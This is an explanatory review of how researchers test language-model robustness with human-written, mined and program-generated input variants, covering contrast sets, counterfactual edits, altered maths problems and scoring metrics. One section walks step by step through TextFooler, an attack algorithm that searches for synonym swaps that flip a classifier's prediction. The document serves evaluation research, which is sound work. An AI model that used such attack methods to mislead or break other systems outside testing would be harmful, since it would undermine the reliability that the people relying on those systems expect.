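# Human-written and machine-generated input variations for testing the robustness of language models

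## What a perturbed test is and how it is scored

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text a user gives it. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. A robustness test changes these items and checks whether the model still answers correctly. The original item is called the seed input, or seed, and each changed copy is called a variant (many papers say "perturbed input").

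The change can be a typing error, a reworded sentence, or a single swapped word that reverses the question's meaning. A person or a program can make the change, or a researcher can find it in existing text. Researchers disagree about which of these sources gives the best test. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what a variant can reveal that the seed cannot, and how testers calculate a score from right and wrong answers.

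### What a fixed test set misses

Benchmark builders commonly collect their items together, train models on some and hold back the rest for testing. The test items are new to the model, but the same people wrote them under the same instructions. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that test items like these often contain the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them can overstate how well a model will do elsewhere.

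An early demonstration came from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the hypotheses, which crowd workers had written. The classifier still labelled a significant part of the test items correctly, well above the share it would have got by always choosing the most common label. Since it never saw the premises, it must have relied on habits in how the workers wrote the hypotheses.

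Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) give an example of such a habit in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In one of these datasets, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in items where the premise implies the hypothesis. They call this a systematic gap and explain it by treating every possible input as a point on a map, where a winding border separates the inputs whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no. If the writers left whole stretches of the map empty, a straight line may separate the remaining points, and a test set with the same empty stretches will never show that the line is wrong.

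Newer benchmarks have the problem too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests with the question removed. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options, it reached 83%. Correcting a test can make the problem worse. The model scored 87% on an older test called HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of it.

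These figures show that a shortcut exists, but not that any given model uses it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge this. Without the special training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also argues that some success without the question is legitimate, because a model may infer the missing question and then solve it. A low score without the question does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a model the hypothesis and one more word, and it solved 15% of the items on which hypothesis-only models had failed.

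Hiding part of the input reveals something about the data but rather little about the model under test. Changing the input tests the model directly. The tester makes an edit that causes the shortcut to give the wrong answer, or one that should make no difference, and observes what the model does.

### Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it

Researchers call the correct answer to an item its label, even when it is a number or a phrase. A label-preserving change leaves the correct answer the same, while a label-changing change alters it. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Plus*, used both kinds to make eight variants of each of 1,319 school arithmetic questions. In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each, making 18 dollars. Rewording the story leaves the answer at 18. If the ducks instead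 lay 20 eggs and she eats five, bakes with six and charges three dollars each, the answer becomes 27.

The two kinds of change test for opposite faults. A model fails a label-preserving variant when it reacts to a change that should not affect its answer, and it fails a label-changing variant when it ignores a change that should. Research on image classifiers calls these faults excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) presents them as complementary failures with a trade-off between them.

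Language models can give different answers when only the wording of a question changes, and can miss changes that alter its meaning. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and found that changes of wording lowered their average accuracy by 7.72 percentage points, while changes of sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 programming problems with pivotal words reversed, such as "max" changed to "min". They ran the models' programs against the tests for the original problems, so a program that passed had in effect solved the old task. Only 54% of the programs failed. This figure can overstate how often the models followed the change, because a program can also fail the old tests by being broken.

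A model can score high on one kind of variant because of the fault that the other kind detects. If a model has memorised a benchmark and gives the stored answer to anything that resembles a seed, it will pass every label-preserving variant and fail every label-changing one. A similar fault may explain another result of Ismailov and Asanova, in which passing was not a good sign. When they deleted most of the text of each problem but kept the function's descriptive name, the models' programs still passed in about 85% of cases. With a neutral name, the median pass rate fell to 65%.

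Some of these checks do not need an answer key, so a tester can run them on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues swap the city in a tweet to an airline and check whether the model's sentiment prediction changes. In another check, they add "You are lame." and require only that the prediction not become more positive. A model that makes the same wrong prediction for both cities will pass the first check.

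The underlying idea is much older than language models. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that the two sounds are distinct in a language. The Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2011 as a test of machine understanding, uses a similar method with sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy.

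### Where variants come from

Someone who knows the task can edit a seed example by hand and work out the new answer. The best-known result is the contrast set, a seed grouped with a few slightly edited versions that usually have a different label.

Programs apply a rule, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, to as many seeds as the tester likes, and *perturber* (2026) catalogues 68 such changes in 11 families. Some programs are attack algorithms, which search for a small change that makes a given model answer wrongly.

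Mined variants come from existing text, such as an edit history or a collection of real typing errors, in which people made the changes without a test in mind.

A machine can also generate variants for people to check. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft their variants, and human annotators revised 18.85% of the drafts.

The tester must decide whether the person or program making the variants has access to the tested model's responses, a set-up known as having a model in the loop. Attack algorithms require this set-up. Gardner and colleagues rule it out for contrast sets because they think it biases the variants towards the quirks of one model.

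### Four scores from the same answers

Write A for accuracy on the seeds and V for accuracy on the variants. The usual scores are then:

- accuracy drop, in percentage points = A − V
- relative drop = (A − V) / A
- consistency = (seeds the model gets right together with all their variants) / (all seeds)
- attack success rate = (seeds the model gets right, but for which a change makes it wrong) / (seeds the model gets right)

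Suppose two models take a test with ten seeds and two label-preserving variants of each. Both models get seeds 1 to 8 right, miss seeds 9 and 10, and get 15 of the 20 variants right. Model A misses one variant each of seeds 1 to 5. Model B misses one variant of seed 1 and both variants of seeds 9 and 10, the seeds it also missed in their original form.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
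| Accuracy drop | 80% − 75% = 5 points | 80% − 75% = 5 points |
| Relative drop | 5 / 80 = 6.25% | 5 / 80 = 6.25% |
| Consistency | 3 / 10 = 30% | 7 / 10 = 70% |
| Attack success rate | 5 / 8 = 62.5% | 1 / 8 = 12.5% |

The drops are small and identical, yet model A answers a seed and all its variants correctly for only three of the ten seeds. An average lets a gain on one seed cancel a loss on another. Model A missed seeds 9 and 10 but happened to get their four variants right, and those four answers offset most of its five failures on the other seeds.

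With these accuracies, consistency had to be between 30% and 70%. It is lowest when every error occurs on a different seed and highest when errors occur on the same seeds. If the errors were independent, the expected consistency would be about 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 45%. Adding variants also lowers consistency, even when the model stays the same. At 95% accuracy with independent errors, expected consistency is 86% with two variants per seed and 63% with eight. Consistency figures from tests with different numbers of variants per seed are therefore not comparable.

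Real results also show that models with similar drops can differ widely in consistency. In tests by Gardner and colleagues in 2020, one model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on film reviews, and another's fell from 73.2% to 63.3% on the order of events. The drops are nearly equal, at 9.6 and 9.9 points, but consistency was 77.8% for the first model and 40.6% for the second. Part of that difference comes from the second model's lower starting accuracy and the larger number of variants per seed in its test.

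*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to answer every prompt in a family correctly, and do so on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%. Some of that gap must come from the repeats rather than the variants. The selection of prompts also matters, because the researchers kept only seed prompts that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly.

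Li and colleagues use a less strict measure related to consistency. They pair each variant with its seed and count the pairs in which the model gets both right, which gives model A 11 pairs out of 20 and model B 15. In their 2024 results, GPT-4 scored 93.25% on the seeds and 85.58% on the variants, a relative drop of 8.23%, and solved 81.54% of the pairs. The pair score is not enough to calculate how many questions GPT-4 solved in all eight altered versions.

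The relative drop can mislead when the starting accuracy is low. In *RIDE* (2025), whose variants are deliberately harder than the seeds, the 2024 model Qwen2.5-Math-72B fell from 26.67% to 10.00% on one mathematics competition and from 70% to 60% on another. The relative drops are 62.5% and 14.29%, but the tests have 30 and 40 questions, so the model's score fell by five questions on the first and four on the second. The distortion is worse when the drop is computed item by item. By the arithmetic in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of minus 700%, and the drop is undefined for an item that improves from zero.

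Papers define attack success rate in different ways. The formula above counts only seeds the model got right, so that its ordinary errors don't count as successes for the attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, does the same. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes et al., 2021) instead divides by all the perturbed texts. By that definition, models A and B, whose rates differ fivefold under the formula above, both score 5 out of 20.

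### Checking the variants themselves

These scores all assume that the answer key is correct. A variant is valid if people agree that the key's answer is correct for it. If a poorly chosen synonym changes the meaning of a question but the old answer stays in the key, the scorer penalizes a model that answers the new question correctly.

The simplest check is to give people the variants and see whether they choose the expected answer. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants gave the expected label to 71.86% of texts altered by attack algorithms and 88.78% of the originals. The second figure is the baseline, because people do not fully agree with the answer key even on an unaltered test.

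Another measure, used in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), is the filter rate, which compares an attack's success rate before and after people remove the invalid variants. If an attack succeeds on 60% of seeds before this check and 9% after it, its filter rate is 1 − 9/60, or 85%. A variant is usable if it passes every validity check and a tester can score it.

A variant is natural if readers take it for ordinary human writing. Naturalness is separate from whether the answer key is correct, since the key can be wrong for a fluent sentence and right for a clumsy one full of odd synonyms.

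Human checks are worth little if the checkers disagree with one another, and raw agreement flatters them when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Kappa corrects for this. With p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement one would expect by chance,

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 variants, each calls 90 of them valid, and they give the same verdict on 90. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had called only half the variants valid, the same 90 matching verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.80. Li and colleagues report that their annotators agreed at a rate of 90.02%, but a percentage like that could correspond to either value.

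## The case for variants written by people

Editing a question to change its answer takes more skill than swapping two letters, which usually leaves the answer the same. The editor has to know which words the answer depends on, find a small change to them that still gives a sensible question, and work out the new answer. One reading test pairs a paragraph about the athlete Deion Sanders, who played in baseball's 1992 World Series, with the question "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" The listed answer is no, but replacing "win" with "play in" changes it to yes. A program that swaps verbs at random might make the same edit, but it could not detect that the answer had changed, because that depends on the paragraph.

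Gardner and colleagues, who made this edit for one of their contrast sets, cite this difficulty as a reason to use human writers. They accept that rules and paraphrasing programs can supply the easier variants around a seed. To reliably produce variants with a different correct answer, however, a program would in most cases need a model that can already do the task, and anyone with such a model would already have solved the problem being tested. They conclude that people should spend their time on label-changing variants and leave the easy ones to programs.

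The argument dates from 2020, and programs have since become better at writing variants. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a program that rewrites film reviews so that their sentiment flips. Classifiers trained on its output did better on most other kinds of text than classifiers trained on rewrites by crowd workers. However, the program used models trained on labelled sentiment data to steer its rewriting, so it contained a model that could perform the task, which is consistent with the argument.

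Language models now do many such tasks well, so the argument no longer rules out using programs. A weaker version still holds, because a person can work out the answer independently of the model. When a model writes both a variant and its answer key, the key is only as good as the model's grasp of the task, and for the strongest models there is no better model to check it. A person will also make mistakes, but probably different ones.

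### How to build a contrast set

Gardner and colleagues begin with a definition. Let x be a seed, x′ any other input, y′ the correct answer to x′, d(x, x′) the distance between the two inputs, and ε a small limit. The local decision boundary around x is then

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

or in words, all the inputs close to the seed, each with its correct answer. A contrast set is any sample from this collection, usually one in which y′ differs from the seed's own answer.

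The definition leaves two things open: how to measure distance between texts, and how to draw the sample. Counting changed letters would not do, since "win" and "play in" are a few letters apart and give opposite answers, while a full paraphrase changes most of the letters and none of the meaning. Gardner and colleagues leave both matters to the judgement of an expert, preferably one of the people who built the dataset. The procedure is then:

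1. List the phenomena that the dataset should test.
2. Sample seeds from its test set.
3. Edit each seed in one or more small ways that bear on the listed phenomena, without looking at any model's answers. The editors may try a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena deserve the effort, but they should keep this apart from the real editing.
4. Write the correct answer for each variant, ideally with a second person to check it.
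5. Run the model on seeds and variants, and calculate its consistency.

DROP, a reading test that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic over Wikipedia paragraphs, shows how the first step guides the third. The crowd workers who wrote it had left patterns in it. The most common answer to "how many" questions was 2, and questions about which event came first tended to follow the order of the text. The editors therefore added steps of reasoning to some questions, replaced words in others with their opposites ("shortest" became "longest"), and changed the order of events by moving them within the text or question or by changing their dates.

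Because the editors knew the purpose of each edit, they could break the score down by type of edit. On a sample of 100 variants, the tested model, from 2019, scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on reversed questions and 47.3 on rearranged events. These are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The model did worst on rearranged events, though one would expect added steps to be the hardest, which suggests it had been relying on the order of the text.

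Another set tests grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase modifies "demanded". A parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, got both versions right for only 17.3% of such pairs. Each sentence has just two sensible readings, so a score that low means the parser nearly always made the same choice whatever followed "with". A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test, where such cases are too rare to affect the overall score.

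### Ten datasets, and the people who took the same test

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and, on each, tested a model that was at or near the best at the time. The table gives their 2020 scores. The last column gives the time per variant, either as they reported it or as their total hours divided by the number of variants.

| Dataset | Task | Seeds | Variants | Consistency | Minutes per variant |
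|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) |
| IMDb | Tell whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 7.1 |
| MATRES | Say which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 3.7 |
| UD English | Attach a phrase to the right word | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 10 to 15 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Say whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 3 |
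| DROP | Count, sort and calculate over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions on a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 2.8 |
| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1.1 |

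The datasets use different measures, so the rows are not comparable. In each row, the model did 4.6 to 25.7 points worse on the variants.

Writing variants by hand takes a modest amount of time. Gardner and colleagues put the usual time at one to three minutes per variant, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. Their own totals, which include checking, are somewhat higher for MATRES and ROPES and much higher for IMDb, where three people spent about 70 hours on 588 reviews. The IMDb edits took longer because a film review can express the same opinion in many places, and the editor has to find them all. The grammar edits were also slow, because few sentences allow the change and the editor must annotate the new structure by hand.

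A fall in score could also mean that the variants are harder than the seeds, or that some of their answer keys are wrong. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 seeds and one variant of each on four of the datasets, and nobody answered variants they had written.

| Dataset | People, seeds | People, variants | People's fall | Model's fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
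| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

This is convincing for the film reviews, where people's scores hardly changed after the edits and the model lost almost ten points. It is less convincing for Quoref, where people lost 6.8 points, nearly half as much as the model. A good part of the model's drop there may come from questions that are harder or less clear. With a sample of about 100, differences of several points could also be due to chance.

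The control has other weaknesses. The people tested were specialists who knew what the edits were for, so they might score higher than ordinary readers would. The control also lacks human scores for DROP and MC-TACO, the two datasets on which the models' scores dropped most.

Even where the control is sound, a contrast set can reveal a model's faults but cannot show that it has none. Nobody can label every input near a seed, so Gardner and colleagues treat the measured consistency as an upper limit on how well the model's decisions match the correct ones. They note that ordinary test sets have the same limitation, but an ordinary test set is at least a random sample of something, and its score is an estimate for other items of the same kind. Experts choose the edits in a contrast set, so its score applies only to the kinds of edit they chose. The 78.8% consistency on PERSPECTRUM is a result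 about negated claims, because negation was the only edit its writers made, and the grammar set covers a single ambiguity with 150 sentences edited by one person.

### Crowd workers and the flipped label

Experts are scarce, and an earlier, larger project used crowd workers instead. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave workers a text and a new label and asked them to edit the text to fit the label. For example, a worker might have to turn a negative film review into a positive one while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

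The idea comes from the study of cause and effect. In the original reviews, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, and simple classifiers learned to rely on both words. Neither word makes a review negative or positive, so the workers left them in place when they reversed the opinion. When the original and revised reviews are combined, each such word occurs equally often with both labels, and a classifier that relies on it will do no better than chance.

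The researchers recruited 713 workers in the United States with a record of approved work and paid them 65 cents per revision. Revising a review took about five minutes, and revising a sentence took about four. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2% because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, they found neither revision acceptable.

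For natural language inference, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to make each of the two other labels correct. Three different workers then judged every new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept a seed only if all its revisions were valid, and so discarded about 9% of the data. The whole project cost $10,778.14.

Testing models on the revised texts exposed the shortcuts. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of original reviews right but only 51.0% of revised ones, about what guessing would give. BERT, a 2018 language model trained on far more text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Its accuracy dropped more on inference. After training on half a million original pairs, it scored 90.4% on new original pairs, 74.3% where workers had rewritten the hypothesis and 54.3% where they had rewritten the premise.

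The clearest result came from a classifier that never saw the premise. It scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with a rewritten premise, compared with 34.6% for always giving the most common label. The rewriting kept each hypothesis but changed its correct label, so the patterns the classifier had learned from the hypotheses usually led to the wrong answer.

### What the writers did not think of

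Kaushik and colleagues also intended the edits to be used as training data. BERT's accuracy on tweets was 82.9% when it was trained on both original and revised reviews, compared with 79.3% when it was trained on the same number of original reviews. For natural language inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) later found that training with the edits had no advantage over the same amount of ordinary data and sometimes made models less robust. The paper still recommends such edits for testing.

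Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for the reason. Take the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking", or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the label flips while the number stays the same, so the model learns to treat the number as irrelevant, like the word "horror" in a film review. Joshi and He prove that a simple linear model trained on such edits can perform worse than one trained without them, if the edited words carry too small a share of the information about the label.

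Joshi and He then sorted the crowd workers' edits to inference examples by type. Replacing a short phrase was the most common, with 2,760 examples, while 200 edits added or removed a negation. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions. The same model scored 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, while a model trained on the same number of unedited examples scored 69.3%. Accuracy on a different inference dataset rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit but kept the number of examples fixed.

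The edits also strengthened a bias they were supposed to remove. Workers asked for a contradiction often inserted "not" or "no", which made negation an even better clue to contradiction. On two tests using pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, models trained on the edits scored 49.6% and 55.7%, while models trained on unedited pairs scored 57.5% and 63.3%.

These experiments concern training, so they bear on testing only indirectly. Testing a model on a narrow set of edits does not harm the model, but the test will miss any fault that appears only under an edit nobody made. Adding more seeds will not help if the editors keep making the same kinds of changes. Writers' habits, which made the original datasets misleading, can also reappear in the variants. BERT could tell revised film reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

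Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest a partial remedy. When two workers flipped the same review, both changed on average only 25.5% of the places that either changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. Different people evidently find different ways to reverse a review. The researchers picked one of the two revisions at random for the final dataset, but a tester who kept both would get more variety from the same budget.

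### Altered mathematics problems

The strongest models now handle film reviews and sentence pairs well, and recent work in this tradition has moved to mathematics. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, started from 279 problems at the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of problems from American high-school competitions. They recruited 12 PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds to write two variants of each problem. Both variants had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer. The simple variant had to be solvable by the same method as the original, while the hard variant had to require a different method.

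In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 ways to pick three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle of the three, which happens in a third of the cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, reasoned that all three must sit together and answered 1/12, though it solved the problem in half of its 20 attempts.

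The writers checked their own work, and a second writer verified each answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem on which the 2024 model o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. This last check can only raise o1-mini's score, because it catches wrong answers in the key that would have counted against the model but misses any that the model also gave.

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all released in 2024 or earlier. These are some of the results, in per cent:

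| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The simple variants made little difference to the best models, but the hard ones lowered the scores of all of them. o1-mini solved the original, the simple variant or both for 274 problems, but failed the hard variant of 56 of these. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 207 and 113.

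### Fragile, or just harder?

Huang and colleagues interpret these failures as a new form of memorisation, in which a model learns a method and applies it without checking that it still fits. But they designed the hard variants to need more advanced mathematics, and they say that the lower scores indicate a more difficult test. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard changes make the problems more complex. The failures may therefore show limited mathematical knowledge rather than a lack of robustness, as when a student can solve a quadratic equation but not a quintic.

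*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly distinguishes failure at a task from performance that looks adequate but proves unstable under minor variations. By that definition, a drop in performance on the hard variants is evidence of instability only to the extent that something other than difficulty caused it.

The researchers read 20 of the wrong answers and estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If the first figure held for all 56 of o1-mini's failures, memorised methods would account for about 22 of them, and the other 34 would be ordinary mistakes on harder problems. Because the researchers read only 20 answers, the true share could easily be half the estimate or one and a half times it.

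In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues gave the model the original problem and its worked solution before it attempted the variant. On the simple variants, this raised GPT-4o's score from 62.0% to 77.1%. On the hard variants, o1-mini solved 24 problems that it had previously failed and failed 24 that it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the worked solution, which they say led the model to the wrong method. Some of these failures must be due to chance, however, since a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chance alone would also produce equal numbers of new successes and new failures.

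Comparing how people score on the originals and the hard variants, as Gardner and colleagues did with their own test sets, would help here, but Huang and colleagues do not report those scores. Another option is to compare the hard variants with new problems of equal difficulty that resemble nothing in the benchmark. If models did worse on the variants, the familiar wording would be the cause. Without such a comparison, the simple variants are the cleaner test of robustness, and the best 2024 models were already steady on those.

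The two sets remain in use. *Seirênes* (2026), which trains models to ignore distracting text, includes both in its robustness tests and reports plain accuracy on each. A high score on the hard set shows that a model is good at difficult mathematics, but not how much accuracy the model lost when the problems changed.

### Writing the solution once

The nearest successor in 2026 is *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition on 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them previously unpublished. Entrants predict whether a model that solved a problem will still solve it after a change. Mathematicians replace the numbers in a problem with blanks, specify the allowed values, and write the solution as a short program. A computer can then generate as many variants as the organisers like, each with its correct answer. The organisers report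 that these variants can systematically mislead frontier models, including GPT 5.2.

This arrangement answers the original argument for human writers, because a person has to understand the problem only once and the program can then generate many variants. It also multiplies any mistake the person makes. The organisers print an example, a geometry problem about a triangle with sides BC, CA and AB. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of a length written as a fraction in lowest terms. The solution program searches for the best-fitting fraction with a denominator below 1,000. For sides of 101, 120 and 40, which satisfy the stated constraints, the exact denominator is 448,709, so the program returns a wrong answer. Unless a later step filters out such values, a model that solved the problem correctly would lose the point.

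Early analysis of the competition's data shows that the results depend heavily on which kinds of change the organisers include. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) analysed the 71 labels in the organisers' labelled data, which cover 36 problems and record whether a given model's success on a given problem was robust. One kind of change, adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, determined most of the labels. Among four open models, the labels agreed in all 20 cases where two models had a label for the same problem. In this small sample, the test distinguished fragile problems from robust ones but did not distinguish between the models.

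## The case for variants generated by programs

Hand-written test sets are small, because an editor usually needs one to three minutes per variant. The fixed rules in *perturber* take a median of 23.8 microseconds per text, so one computer could produce a million variants in under half a minute.

Speed is useful mainly because the extra data allow more kinds of tests. A tester can apply one change to every item in a benchmark and know exactly what the change was and how strong it was. Given the same text and random seed, the program will produce an identical variant, so another laboratory can repeat the test. If the variants leak into a model's training data, the tester can generate new ones. With a dozen or more versions of each item, a tester can also tell whether a model fails because the question is hard or because of its wording.

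Programs generate input variants by applying fixed rules, searching for edits that make a particular model fail, or prompting a language model to rewrite the text.

### Rules that edit the text

A fixed transformation edits a text without using any model's answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta, includes a typical typo rule. It picks words at random and then changes random characters in them, with a probability of 0.5 at each step. Other rules split or merge words, insert runs of one to ten spaces, or put five quotation marks at each end of the question.

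A tester can raise a program's numerical settings one step at a time, for example to double the number of typos in a question. Few human editors could control misspelling so exactly. As Romanou and colleagues added more typos to each question, the accuracy of two large open models fell steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks around the question did little harm at any setting, while quotation marks did more harm as their number grew.

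Some rules have to analyse the sentence first. The synonym rule in *perturber* works out which sense of a word fits the context and looks up a replacement in WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. To change sentence structure, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* uses a parser to find the subject, object and other parts of each sentence, then checks a list of conditions to determine which rewrites are possible. For example, turning an active sentence into a passive one requires a subject and a direct object. The passive rule also skips sentences whose main verb is "have", presumably because "a car is had by Anna" is not natural English. If several rewrites qualify, the program picks one at random. A language model then carries out the rewrite and handles the grammar.

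### Programs that search for a failure

A fixed rule makes the same edit whether or not it affects the model. An attack algorithm queries the model and looks for an edit that does. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe one called TextFooler, which needs only the model's answer and its confidence in that answer. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the seed in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the prediction, add the rise in confidence in the new label. The result is the word's influence.
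2. Sort the words by influence, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most influential word, list up to 50 close synonyms. The program finds them with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning, and requires a similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a second program rates the new sentence as too unlike the old one.
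6. Try what is left on the model. If any candidate flips the prediction, keep the one that changes the sentence least and stop. If none does, keep the one that lowers the model's confidence most and move on to the next word.

One film review used to test TextFooler reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's label changed from negative to positive.

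In the 2019 results, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When the program changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Random editing would therefore have missed most of the failures, which is the best argument for having a program search for the words to change.

The filters in steps 4 and 5 limit changes in meaning but weaken the attack. Without the sentence check, BERT's accuracy fell further, to 6.2%, but the program also made worse substitutions, such as "diction" for "expressive". Even with both filters, some edits change the right answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is that a kid in a red hat is running, and the hypothesis is "a kid is running". If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl", the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise, but the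 answer key is unchanged.

The variants are also specific to the model under attack. An older and weaker classifier correctly labelled 84.1% of the long film reviews that had fooled BERT. A set of such variants is therefore a poor basis for comparing models unless the tester attacks each model separately. The method also needs confidence scores, which not every commercial model provides.

### Paraphrases on request

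Language models can rewrite a whole sentence in ways that no list of rules covers. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave GPT-4o mini one benchmark question at a time and asked for five paraphrases that kept the meaning and avoided negations. They obtained about 265,000 paraphrases from about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. The tester gives up some control, because the type and strength of the change vary from one rewrite to the next. The same prompt can also produce different text on another day, which is why *perturber* excludes its 16 model-written changes from its guarantee of repeatability. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the paraphrases.

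Lunardi and colleagues then tested 34 models, mostly open models from 2024 or earlier, on the six wordings of each question. On average, the models gave the same answer to all six wordings for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy was usually lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. On MMLU, it was lower for 28 models, about the same for five and higher for one.

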